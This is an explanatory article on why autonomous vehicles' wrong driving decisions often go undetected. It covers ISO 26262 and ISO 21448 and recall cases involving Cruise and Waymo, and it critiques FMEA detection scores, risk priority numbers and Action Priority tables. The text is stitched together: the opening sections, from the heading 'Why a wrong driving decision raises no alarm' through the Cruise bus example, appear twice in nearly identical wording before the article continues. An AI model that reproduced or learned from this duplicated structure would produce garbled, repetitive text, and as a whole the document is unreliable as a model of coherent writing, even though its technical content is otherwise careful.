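# Detecting hazardous decisions by autonomous vehicles before they cause damage

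## Why a wrong driving decision raises no alarm

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human. Several companies run such systems on public roads as robotaxis, with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) probably gives the largest published total mileage. The system repeatedly chooses a path and a speed, and some of those choices are bad. A hazardous decision is a choice of path, speed or manoeuvre that can lead to harm in the situation at hand, whether or not harm follows. Detecting one means recognising it early enough for a person or software to act. Engineers who rate vehicle risks often score this detectability alongside severity and frequency.

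Wrong driving decisions are hard to detect because they often come from a system in working order. A dead camera or a loose connector disturbs a signal that a diagnostic circuit monitors. When a vehicle decides to carry on towards an obstacle, those signals stay normal, because the sensors deliver their data, the software runs on schedule and the brakes would work if a command reached them. Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning one that gives no warning to the system, the driver or the operator.

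### From sensor data to a driving command

Engineers have traditionally built these systems as a chain of separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate what is around the vehicle and how each object is moving. This estimate is the internal scene model. Prediction extends the model into the near future, for example by estimating that the van will keep rolling and the cyclist will probably turn. Planning then selects a trajectory (a path with a speed at each point) that fits the predicted scene, the route and the traffic rules. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

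The division gives each module a clear technical objective and lets an engineer inspect what passes between modules, but it also passes errors from one module to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that later stages can amplify noise from perception. Because the later modules work correctly on the bad input they receive, none of them detects a problem.

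An end-to-end model merges these steps. Developers train one system to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands, and they optimise all of it for the final driving behaviour. Early versions mapped camera images straight to a steering angle, while many of the current designs that Guan and colleagues survey keep structured intermediate layers, such as a bird's-eye view of the road. Merging the steps removes the brittle interfaces, but the model can still get the scene wrong. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which proposes a safety layer around such planners, notes that their internal representations may miss safety-critical road users or misjudge where the vehicle can drive. Engineers also have fewer readable intermediate results in which to look for the mistake.

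Waymo objects to pure end-to-end designs for roughly this reason. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo competes with the companies it is criticising, but the point about readability has support elsewhere in the literature. In Waymo's own design, as described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model exchange learned numerical representations, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which separate software uses to check each trajectory before the car follows it.

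### Who watches the road

Whether a person is supposed to notice a bad decision depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and ISO (2022) reproduces it in ISO 21448. This summary omits Level 0, which has no automation.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
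| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who stands ready |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

At levels 1 and 2, the driver is nominally responsible for noticing a wrong decision. At level 3, the driver may do other things but must take control when the system requests it (Molloy and McDermid, 2022, *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*). However, an error the system does not detect will not trigger a request. Robotaxis operate at level 4, where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for noticing errors.

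### A broken part and a wrong decision

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers broken parts and wrong decisions in separate standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. A fault counts as detected if a safety mechanism finds it within a prescribed time, for instance by detecting the error and alerting the driver through the instrument panel. Engineers can measure this with diagnostic coverage, the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control.

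Fault diagnostics need a reference set in advance, such as a permitted voltage range or a checksum. No such reference exists for the decision to keep going at the present speed. ISO wrote ISO 21448 to address hazardous behavior by systems that rely on sensing their surroundings, which can occur without any of the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The standard's term for the cause is "functional insufficiency", meaning a gap in what the system was specified to do or is able to do. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor's range may be too short. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls these two kinds of gap incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

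Although functional insufficiencies and faults are covered by separate standards, ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, that is, a design mistake present in every copy of the product. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it. A car that drives into an obstacle while behaving exactly as specified has not deviated from its intended function. Someone rating detectability therefore cannot count high diagnostic coverage as evidence that wrong decisions will be detected.

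### From triggering condition to harm

In the worked example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle 60 m ahead and is not braking. Its brakes work properly, responding 0.5 s after a command and then slowing the car at 7 m/s². The automated driving system has not issued that command, and no component reports a fault.

ISO 21448 describes an event like this as a chain. First, a triggering condition, a specific feature of the scenario, activates a functional insufficiency. Here the condition might be heavy rain or a stationary vehicle of an unusual shape, and the insufficiency an object detector that performs poorly on such input. The detector's output is then wrong, and as a result the vehicle fails to brake, which is hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle. This behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. If the scene also contains the conditions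 under which the hazard can do damage, in this case an obstacle in the lane, the result is called a hazardous event. Harm follows only if nobody gains sufficient control of that event in time.

The triggering condition can be quite ordinary. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. (SOTIF is "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448.) The cruise control works as intended on one stretch of road, but on a curve the radar is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane. The insufficiency can also lie in planning. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) considers a car following a truck with plates of ice on it. A weakness in sensing may leave the car following without adjusting its distance. If the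 plates fall, a weakness in planning may cause an evasive manoeuvre, which is not necessarily hazardous.

The worked example deliberately leaves the cause open. The perception software may have missed the stationary vehicle, or it may have detected the vehicle and the prediction software may have predicted that it would drive off. The two failures look identical from the outside, but a monitor that relies on the same perception software could detect only the second.

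### Why nothing reports the error

Molloy and McDermid point out that the decision-making part of the system has to treat the scene model as ground truth, because it has no other source to check the model against. A correct planning algorithm will therefore produce an unsafe path whenever the model is misleading enough.

Something close to this happened in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated city bus. According to the recall narrative quoted by InsideEVs, the car perceived both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still treated it as moving forward, because it was relying on the anticipated motion of the front section, which it could no longer see. By Cruise's account, the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. The recall form of the US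 road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has a field for any warning that can occur. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, that field reads "NR". This is weak evidence, since a manufacturer may enter "NR" for many reasons, but it is consistent with the rest of the account.

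## Why a wrong driving decision raises no alarm

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. Several companies run such systems on public roads as robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more than 200 million driverless miles. The system must repeatedly choose a path and a speed, and some of those choices are bad. A hazardous decision is a choice of path, speed or manoeuvre that can lead to harm in the situation at hand, whether or not harm follows. Detecting one means recognising it early enough for a person or software to act. Engineers who rate vehicle risks often score this detectability alongside severity and frequency.

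Wrong driving decisions are hard to detect because they often come from a system that is working correctly. A dead camera or a loose connector disturbs a signal that a diagnostic circuit monitors, but a decision to continue towards an obstacle does not. The sensors deliver their data, the software runs on schedule and the brakes would work if they received a command. The result is a silent failure, which produces no warning to the system, the driver or the operator.

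### From sensor data to a driving command

Engineers have traditionally built autonomous driving systems as a chain of separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists these as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into an internal scene model, which is an estimate of what is around the vehicle and how those objects are moving. Prediction extends this model into the near future, estimating, for example, that a van will keep rolling and a cyclist will probably turn. Planning then selects a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each point, that fits the predicted scene, the route and the traffic rules. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a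 second later.

Dividing the driving software into modules gives each one a clear technical objective and lets engineers inspect what passes between them, but errors in one module carry into the later ones. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that later stages can amplify noise from perception. The later modules process the bad input correctly, so none of them detects a problem.

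An end-to-end model merges these steps. Developers train one system to go from sensor data to a trajectory or control commands, and optimise all of it for the final driving behaviour. Early versions mapped camera images straight to a steering angle, while many of the current designs that Guan and colleagues survey keep structured intermediate layers, such as a bird's-eye view of the road. Merging the steps removes the brittle interfaces between them, but the model can still get the scene wrong. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which proposes a safety layer around such planners, states that their internal representations may miss safety-critical road users or misjudge where the vehicle can drive. Engineers may also have fewer readable intermediate results to check for the mistake.

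Waymo objects to pure end-to-end designs for roughly this reason. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo competes with the companies it criticises, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* also lists poor interpretability among the main problems of end-to-end models. Waymo's own design is between end-to-end and modular. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange learned numerical representations, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which can be used to check a trajectory while the car is driving.

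### Who watches the road

The level of automation determines whether a person has the job of noticing a bad decision. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) reproduces it. At level 0, the driver does everything.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong |
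|---|---|---|---|
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who stands ready |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

At levels 1 and 2, the driver is supposed to detect wrong decisions. Molloy and McDermid (2022) explain in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that at level 3 the driver may do other things but must take control on request. However, a system that does not detect its own error will not issue a request. Robotaxis operate at level 4, where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for detecting errors.

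### A broken part and a wrong decision

ISO handles broken parts and wrong decisions in separate standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. A fault counts as detected if a safety mechanism finds it within a prescribed time, for instance by detecting the error and alerting the driver through the instrument panel. Engineers measure this with diagnostic coverage, the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control.

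Diagnostics of this sort need a reference fixed in advance, such as a permitted voltage range or a checksum. No such reference exists for the decision to keep going at the present speed. ISO 21448 notes that a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave hazardously even when it has none of the faults ISO 26262 covers. It calls the cause a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the system's specification or a limit on its technical capability. Examples include a specification that omits an uncommon road sign and a sensor whose range is too short.

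The distinction is less clear than having two standards suggests. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, roughly a design mistake shared by every copy of the product. It separates the two because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it. A car that drives into an obstacle while behaving exactly as its designers specified has not deviated from its intended function. When rating detectability, even a well-supported high diagnostic coverage figure is therefore not evidence that wrong decisions will be detected.

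### From triggering condition to harm

In the worked example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle 60 m ahead, and it does not brake. The brakes work, and would respond 0.5 s after a command and then slow the car at 7 m/s². The automated driving system has not issued that command, and no component reports a fault.

ISO 21448 describes an event like this as a chain of causes. First, a triggering condition, which is a specific feature of the scenario, activates a functional insufficiency. Here the condition might be heavy rain or a stationary vehicle of an unusual shape, and the insufficiency is the object detector's poor performance on such input. The detector's wrong output then leads to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle, in this case a failure to brake. This behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. If the scene also contains the conditions under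 which the hazard can do damage, here an obstacle in the lane, the result is a hazardous event. Harm follows only if nobody gains sufficient control of that event in time.

The triggering condition can be ordinary. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024; SOTIF is "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. It works as intended most of the time, but on a curve the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane late. The insufficiency can also lie in planning. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives the example of a truck with plates of ice on it. Because of a weakness in sensing, the car behind may not adjust its distance. If the plates fall, a weakness in planning may then make the car swerve,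 which is not necessarily hazardous.

The worked example doesn't specify the cause of the wrong decision. The perception software may have missed the stationary vehicle, or it may have detected the vehicle but the prediction software predicted that it would drive off. The two failures look identical from the outside, but a monitor that relies on the same perception software has little chance of catching the first.

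### Why nothing reports the error

A wrong driving decision often raises no alarm because the error is in the scene model. Molloy and McDermid point out that the decision-making part of the system has no other source to check this model against, so it has to treat the model as ground truth. A correct planning algorithm can then produce an unsafe path when the model is misleading enough.

Something close to this happened in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated city bus. According to the recall narrative quoted by InsideEVs, the car perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that it would move forward, because it was relying on the anticipated motion of the front section, which the sensors could no longer see. Cruise says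 the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. The recall form of the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has a field for any warning that can occur, and the entry in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* is "NR". This is weak evidence that there was no warning, but it is consistent with the rest of the account.

The vehicle also has no reference against which to check a planning decision when it makes it. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a refinement of the ISO 21448 model, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) note that engineers can define a perception error against ground truth, but that prediction and planning have no ground truth. A good prediction reflects the range of plausible futures, so a single surprising outcome does not prove it wrong. A plan can only be judged as better or worse, or by how close it is to a desired policy. Even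 for perception, complete ground truth is unavailable on the road, because a complete and objective scene exists only in simulation.

Waymo encountered this problem with a pickup truck that was being towed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the pickup as persistently angled to the tow truck instead of following straight behind it, a position in which the software may predict its motion wrongly. Only the pickup's actual path could show that the prediction was wrong, and by then the robotaxi had hit it. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that another Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup a few minutes later, so even the first collision did not produce a warning in time for the second vehicle.

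Many errors cause no damage. An object detector may miss a vehicle in one camera frame and find it again in the next. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that somewhat harder braking afterwards can compensate for a momentary lapse, while a persistent one may become impossible to compensate for. Suppose the stationary vehicle in the worked example drops out of the scene model for a single frame. The car then brakes slightly later and harder, a passenger notices nothing, and the stop looks normal in the records. An alarm on every missed frame would be useless because many of these misses are harmless. The danger depends on the pattern of misses, such as the total time the obstacle is missing from the model as the car approaches. How much missing time is tolerable depends on the time available.

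An action that is hazardous in one scene is also harmless in most others. Not braking is the right thing to do on an empty road, and a detector that has stopped seeing vehicles does no harm until there is one in the way. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that a hazard may bring no harm without a safety-critical situation around it. In November 2026, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported that Waymo had filed recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. Its vehicles could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays the company's statement that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem. The California Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless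 called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Both can be true, because a vehicle that wrongly enters a closed lane hits no workers if none are there, and the mistake then adds nothing to a count of crashes.

Other road users can also hide an error by preventing the crash it would have caused. In the worked example, the stationary vehicle may pull away or change lane before the car arrives, a possibility that Czarnecki and Kuwajima include in their account of the causal chain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, on Cruise's recall over unexpected hard braking, describes the risk as a rear-end collision from a close-following road user. Whether needless braking causes a crash therefore depends largely on the driver behind, and a driver who stops in time prevents the crash that would have been the most visible evidence of the error.

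### Three occasions for detection

Engineers can catch a hazardous decision in testing before release, in the seconds before impact, or in fleet data after an error that happened to do no harm. Waymo has tools for each, and they work under very different conditions.

Before release, engineers know the true scene because they built it in simulation. Waymo runs closed-loop simulations, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, because, it argues, traffic in replayed recordings doesn't respond to what the car does. Engineers also have time to repeat a scenario with small changes until the car makes a wrong decision. But a test can reveal only the hazards in its scenarios, and ISO 21448 devotes a clause to hazardous scenarios that are still unknown.

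Detection in the seconds before impact is the only kind that can still save the car involved, but it must work quickly and without access to the true scene. It can come from an attentive human or from a runtime monitor, which is software that watches the driving system during operation and sends a signal when it classifies the behaviour as unsafe. Waymo uses a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if the path risks a collision.

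After a drive, the log provides some of the information that was missing when the car made its decision, such as where the pickup truck actually went. Waymo's Critic, an AI system that reviews driving logs, automatically flags poor behaviour. According to Waymo, the company then generates better alternatives as training data and tests the result in simulation before updating the fleet. This helps cars on later drives, provided the bad decision left enough evidence in the log for the Critic to find it.

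Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives the share of hazardous decisions that any of these tools catches. The November recalls show that some hazardous decisions got past testing and the onboard layer on public freeways, but not how many others the same tools stopped, so they are weak evidence that the tools are ineffective. They do give reason to ask when the detection happens whenever good detectability is claimed. A simulation that exposes the missed braking every time it runs is valuable, but it can't help a car that is already 60 m from the obstacle.

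## Scoring the risk when detection is poor

Developers can't fix every known weakness before release, so they rank them. The car industry usually uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a system can fail and scores each one for severity, frequency and detectability. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the US military described the method in 1949 and Ford brought it to carmaking in the 1970s. In the traditional version, the team multiplies the three scores, so poor detectability alone can raise the product tenfold.

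### One row of the analysis

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out a generic procedure. The team breaks the system down into functions and lists the ways each function could fail, which are the failure modes. It then looks for the causes of each mode and works out the effects, both locally and on the whole system. Next come three scores from 1 to 10: severity (S) for the effect, occurrence (O) for the likelihood of the failure, and detection (D) for the difficulty of finding it. Finally the team proposes actions. The current handbook, which the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published jointly in 2019, has seven steps. As VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) describes them, they start with project planning and end with a documented result. (VDA QMC is the German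 association's quality management centre.)

For the car that does not brake for a stationary vehicle 60 m ahead, one row might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Brake for a stationary vehicle in the lane |
| Failure mode | The driving system issues no braking command |
| Effect | Collision, possibly fatal |
| Cause | The object detector misses a stationary vehicle of unusual shape |
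| Existing prevention control | Training data that include stationary vehicles |
| Existing detection control | General simulation and road tests, none aimed at this cause |
| Scores | S = 10, O = 3, D = 9 |

The row covers only one cause. A wrong prediction that the vehicle will drive off needs its own row, because a test that exposes one error may miss the other.

Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on where the team draws the boundary of the system. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies FMEA to a sign-recognition system, where misreading a 60 km/h limit as 120 km/h is the failure and dangerous speeding is the effect. In an FMEA of the whole vehicle, the same misreading would be a cause. Two teams can therefore correctly give the same event different detection scores, since one scores how easily it can find a misread sign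 and the other how easily it can find a speeding car.

According to Barsalou, one weakness of FMEA is that it does not consider failures that require several events together. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also warns that the method may miss interactions between failures. This matters because a wrong driving decision may require more than one triggering condition at once. For example, a detector might cope with either heavy rain or an oddly shaped trailer alone but fail when it meets both. If the team writes one row for rain and another for shape, the table will leave out the dangerous combination.

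The traditional way to combine the scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000:

RPN = S × O × D = 10 × 3 × 9 = 270

Suppose the team improves detection alone and brings D down to 3. The row's score falls by two thirds, to 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, even though the collision would be just as severe and the object detector is as likely as before to miss the vehicle. Whether the lower score is justified depends on what the team did to reduce D.

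### What a detection score has to rest on

A high number on the detection scale means poor detection. The table gives selected levels for a product design. Level 7 follows the official corrections to the published handbook, in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020). The wording of the other levels comes from VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a set of slides on the draft handbook.

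| D | Detection control |
|---|---|
| 10 | No test, or a test that cannot detect the failure |
| 9 | A general test, not designed to detect this cause or failure mode |
| 7 | A new test method, not yet proven, early enough to change production tools |
| 4 | A proven test procedure applied to a new pattern of use |
| 3 | A proven test procedure with the same pattern of use as the previous product |
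| 2 | Simulation that correlates closely with operating conditions, plus physical tests with high confidence |
| 1 | Detection of the cause that the team has already validated |

The row in the worked example gets a detection rating of 9 because the developer has only general tests. To justify a 3, the developer would need a procedure aimed at missed stationary vehicles and evidence that the procedure finds them. A new simulation suite that nobody has yet checked against known failures fits a rating of 7, which gives an RPN of 210.

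All these levels describe tests done before the design goes into production, so a runtime monitor in the car doesn't improve D, however good it is. The handbook has a separate monitoring rating for detection on the road, which also depends on whether the response comes in time.

Other scales do include on-board monitoring in D. On Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018), a failure that nobody can detect in service scores 10, and one that automatic continuous monitoring is certain to detect scores 1. The wording for the scores in between is generous. A failure that such monitoring will "possibly" detect scores 3, whereas one that planned periodic offline checks will "most likely" detect scores 6. With a monitor that caught one missed vehicle in ten, the failure could arguably score 3, because the monitoring is automatic and continuous and will possibly detect it.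 Readers of somebody else's FMEA therefore need to know which scale it used before they can interpret D = 3.

The score should also describe a control that already exists. Teams often write the improved rating next to a planned action, which can be delayed. The corrections to the handbook state that if the team takes no action, the risk of failure does not change and the priority does not fall. In Barsalou's account of the procedure, the team re-evaluates the rating only after entering the completed action and its date. In the worked example, a decision to buy a better simulator leaves D at 9. D also stays at 9, or very close to it, if the developer has finished a test suite but never run it on software with this weakness, because the suite has not been shown to detect anything.

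The detection rating depends on the kind of control as well as on whether one exists. Quality Digest notes that in the handbook's tables for manufacturing processes, human inspection cannot earn a detection rating better than 6. That limit does not carry over directly to driving, but it is a reason to be cautious about giving a 2 or 3 to a control that consists of someone paying attention.

### Published scores for automated vehicles

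The largest set of published scores comes from Güngör and Kurt (2025), in *Seviye 3 ve Seviye 4 Otonom Araçlarda FMEA Yöntemi Kullanılarak*. They took 614 NHTSA crash reports on level 3 and level 4 vehicles, coded the risk factors in each report, and estimated severity, occurrence and detection. They gave 436 of the crashes, or 71%, a detection score of 8, and only three a worse score. They concluded that efforts to make automated vehicles safer should start with detectability.

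The figure is less informative about the vehicles' own decisions than it seems. Other road users contributed to 513 of the 614 crashes, so at least 335 of the 436 crashes with D = 8 involved one. For many of them, the cause that was hard to foresee may well have been another driver's behaviour. The scores for individual risk factors point the same way:

| Risk factor | O | S (damage) | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
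| Other road users | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |
| Weather | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Vehicle and system malfunctions | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Adapting quickly to different traffic conditions | 6 | 4 | 4 | 96 |

The last factor is probably the closest to a wrong driving decision, and Güngör and Kurt gave it one of their better detection scores. They read its low RPN as evidence that automated vehicles adapt well. The RPN could instead be low because crash reports describe collisions, and a planning mistake may leave little trace in them.

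Every case in the sample was also a crash. If a vehicle's software or its operator notices a wrong decision in time, there is usually no crash and no report, so the sample leaves out most of the wrong decisions that were caught. Detectability would therefore look poor in this sample even if monitors caught nearly everything. The occurrence scores have a related problem, since they seem largely to follow each factor's share of the crashes rather than how often the factor arises per kilometre driven.

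Güngör and Kurt estimated the detection scores from the text of the reports. They define level 8 only as a "remote" chance of discovering the cause and name no test or monitor that would justify the level. They acknowledge that crash reports alone are insufficient and ask for expert assessments, user experience and technical data from the vehicles. Their recommendation to improve detection may be right, but these 614 reports are weak evidence for making it the top priority.

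Kajtazi, in *Procena rizika primene veštačke inteligencije u automobilskoj industriji*, a paper drawn from a master's thesis, rated the risks of AI in cars more broadly. Algorithm errors and sensor failures together received an RPN of 378, the highest in the analysis, compared with 315 for cyberattacks and 216 for uneven infrastructure. Kajtazi classed all three as unacceptable. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 can produce 378 only as 6 × 7 × 9, so the detection score must be one of those numbers, but we can't tell which from the total. A bigger problem is that algorithm errors and sensor failures are in the same row, because diagnostics can often find a dead sensor but not a wrong decision, and no single value of D can describe both.

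Some developers leave detection out of the score. *UDMC* (2025), which presents a decision-making and control framework for urban driving, includes an FMEA that uses only S × O. The stated reason is that automated driving takes place without human intervention. That is a fair objection to a detection score that assumes an attentive driver, but software can detect failures too. Without D, the worked example scores 30 whether the developer has an excellent test for missed vehicles or none, and a silent failure scores the same as an obvious one with the same S and O.

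### Scoring the steps of model development

"The object detector misses an unusual vehicle" is an awkward entry for the cause column, because the weakness lies in a trained model and engineers can seldom fix it by correcting a line of code. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues therefore analyse the process that produced the model. The team comes from Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They adapt the process FMEA, which manufacturers normally use for production lines, and treat machine-learning development as a line with eleven steps. These run from requesting and collecting data, through training and tuning, to deployment, validation and the analysis of feedback from the field.

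For each step, the template lists ways the step can go wrong, possible causes and good practice that might prevent or reveal the problem. The missed vehicle in the worked example could start at several of them:

- **Collecting data.** The fleet may have recorded too few stationary vehicles of unusual shape. The suggested remedy is diverse sampling that includes rare events.
- **Analysing the model.** The developers may rely on one overall metric, in which a rare class of misses hardly shows. Schmitt and colleagues recommend several metrics and a thorough analysis of the errors.
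- **Validating the model.** If the test set lacks the same vehicles as the training set, the model passes and the developers gain false confidence. An independent test set and real-world testing could expose the gap.

This makes the detection score much easier to assign. A reviewer can count the stationary trailers in the validation set and rate the control accordingly, instead of judging in general terms how detectable a neural network's mistakes are. Detection also happens earlier, when the developer can still collect more data.

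Some of the pairings in the template are weak. It offers better documentation of data transformations as the remedy for inadequate feature engineering (the choice of input variables), and tuning the training settings as the remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm. Documentation helps an engineer trace a mistake afterwards but does not find it, and tuning does not replace an unsuitable algorithm. Schmitt and colleagues also state that future work must provide a proof of concept, so there are no results yet on whether teams using the template find more weaknesses than teams without it. A good score in such a row means that the developer is likely to notice a gap in its data, but it is weak evidence that the car could notice a missed vehicle on the road.

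The template leaves the severity, occurrence, detection and RPN columns as they are in standard practice, so any flaw in the multiplication carries over.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying them can give very different failures the same RPN. In an example from Quality Digest, one failure has S = 10, O = 8 and D = 3, and another has S = 3, O = 8 and D = 10, so both have an RPN of 240. Controls catch most cases of the first failure, but those they miss can kill somebody. The second nearly always escapes detection, but at worst it causes a minor annoyance.

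The older manuals recognised the problem, and engineers gave attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN. That rule keeps teams from ignoring the worst failures but does not help rank them against each other. Because an autonomous vehicle may collide with things, a large part of its failure list has a severity of 9 or 10.

The steps on the scales are also very uneven. In the occurrence table that Güngör and Kurt use, a score of 3 corresponds to one failure in 15,000 and a score of 4 to one in 2,000. Moving from 3 to 4 makes the failure 7.5 times as frequent but raises the RPN by only a third. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to radiotherapy, calls the occurrence and detection scales "highly non-linear" but still multiplies the scores for consistency and convenience.

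The fall from 270 to 90 in the worked example therefore doesn't mean that risk fell by two-thirds. If, for illustration, the tests find 10% of such failures at D = 9 and 90% at D = 3, the share that escapes drops from 90% to 10%, a ninefold improvement. If they find 99% at D = 3, the share drops to 1%, a ninetyfold improvement. The detection scales above don't assign percentages to their levels, so the RPN is the same in both cases.

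Some severity scales cause detection to be counted twice. On the scale Güngör and Kurt use, levels 9 and 10 describe hazards that arrive without warning, so a failure's silence worsens both its severity score and its detection score. The draft handbook's severity scale avoids this by giving a 10 to anything that affects the safe operation of the vehicle, with or without a warning.

### Action Priority

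The 2019 handbook replaces the RPN with Action Priority tables, which AIAG (2019) announced along with revised tables for all three scores. The team looks up its combination of S, O and D to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity influences the result most, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021), the American standard for the method, also introduced Action Priority, although Barsalou notes that it still allows the RPN.

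The two failures that tied at 240 now separate. In the matrix that Barsalou reproduces, the one that can kill is High and the annoyance is Medium. For the most severe failures, with S at 9 or 10, the matrix reads:

| Occurrence | D = 1 | D = 2–4 | D = 5–6 | D = 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |

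With O = 3 and D = 9, the worked example is rated High, so the team must improve its controls or document why the present ones are adequate. If a proven test lowers D to 3, that change alone moves the example to Low and makes further action optional, even though detection has the least weight overall.

That result depends heavily on the occurrence score. If the team had chosen O = 4, the row would stay High at D = 3, and from O = 6 upwards no detection score makes any difference. There are good reasons to doubt the occurrence score of 3. The draft handbook's occurrence table reserves its worst score, 10, for cases such as a first use of new technology without operating experience, or operating conditions that vary widely and can't be reliably predicted. Public roads fit the second description rather well. The corrections to the handbook allow a lower occurrence score based on validation work,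 so a developer with extensive relevant testing could defend one. But when an FMEA moves a possibly fatal driving error from High to Low because of better detection, the occurrence score is the first thing to check.

VDA QMC's slides state that the priority categories rank the need for action to reduce risk, not the risk itself, so a Low priority doesn't mean that the risk is low. A row can be rated Low because the team already has good controls, and it should keep that rating only as long as those controls work.

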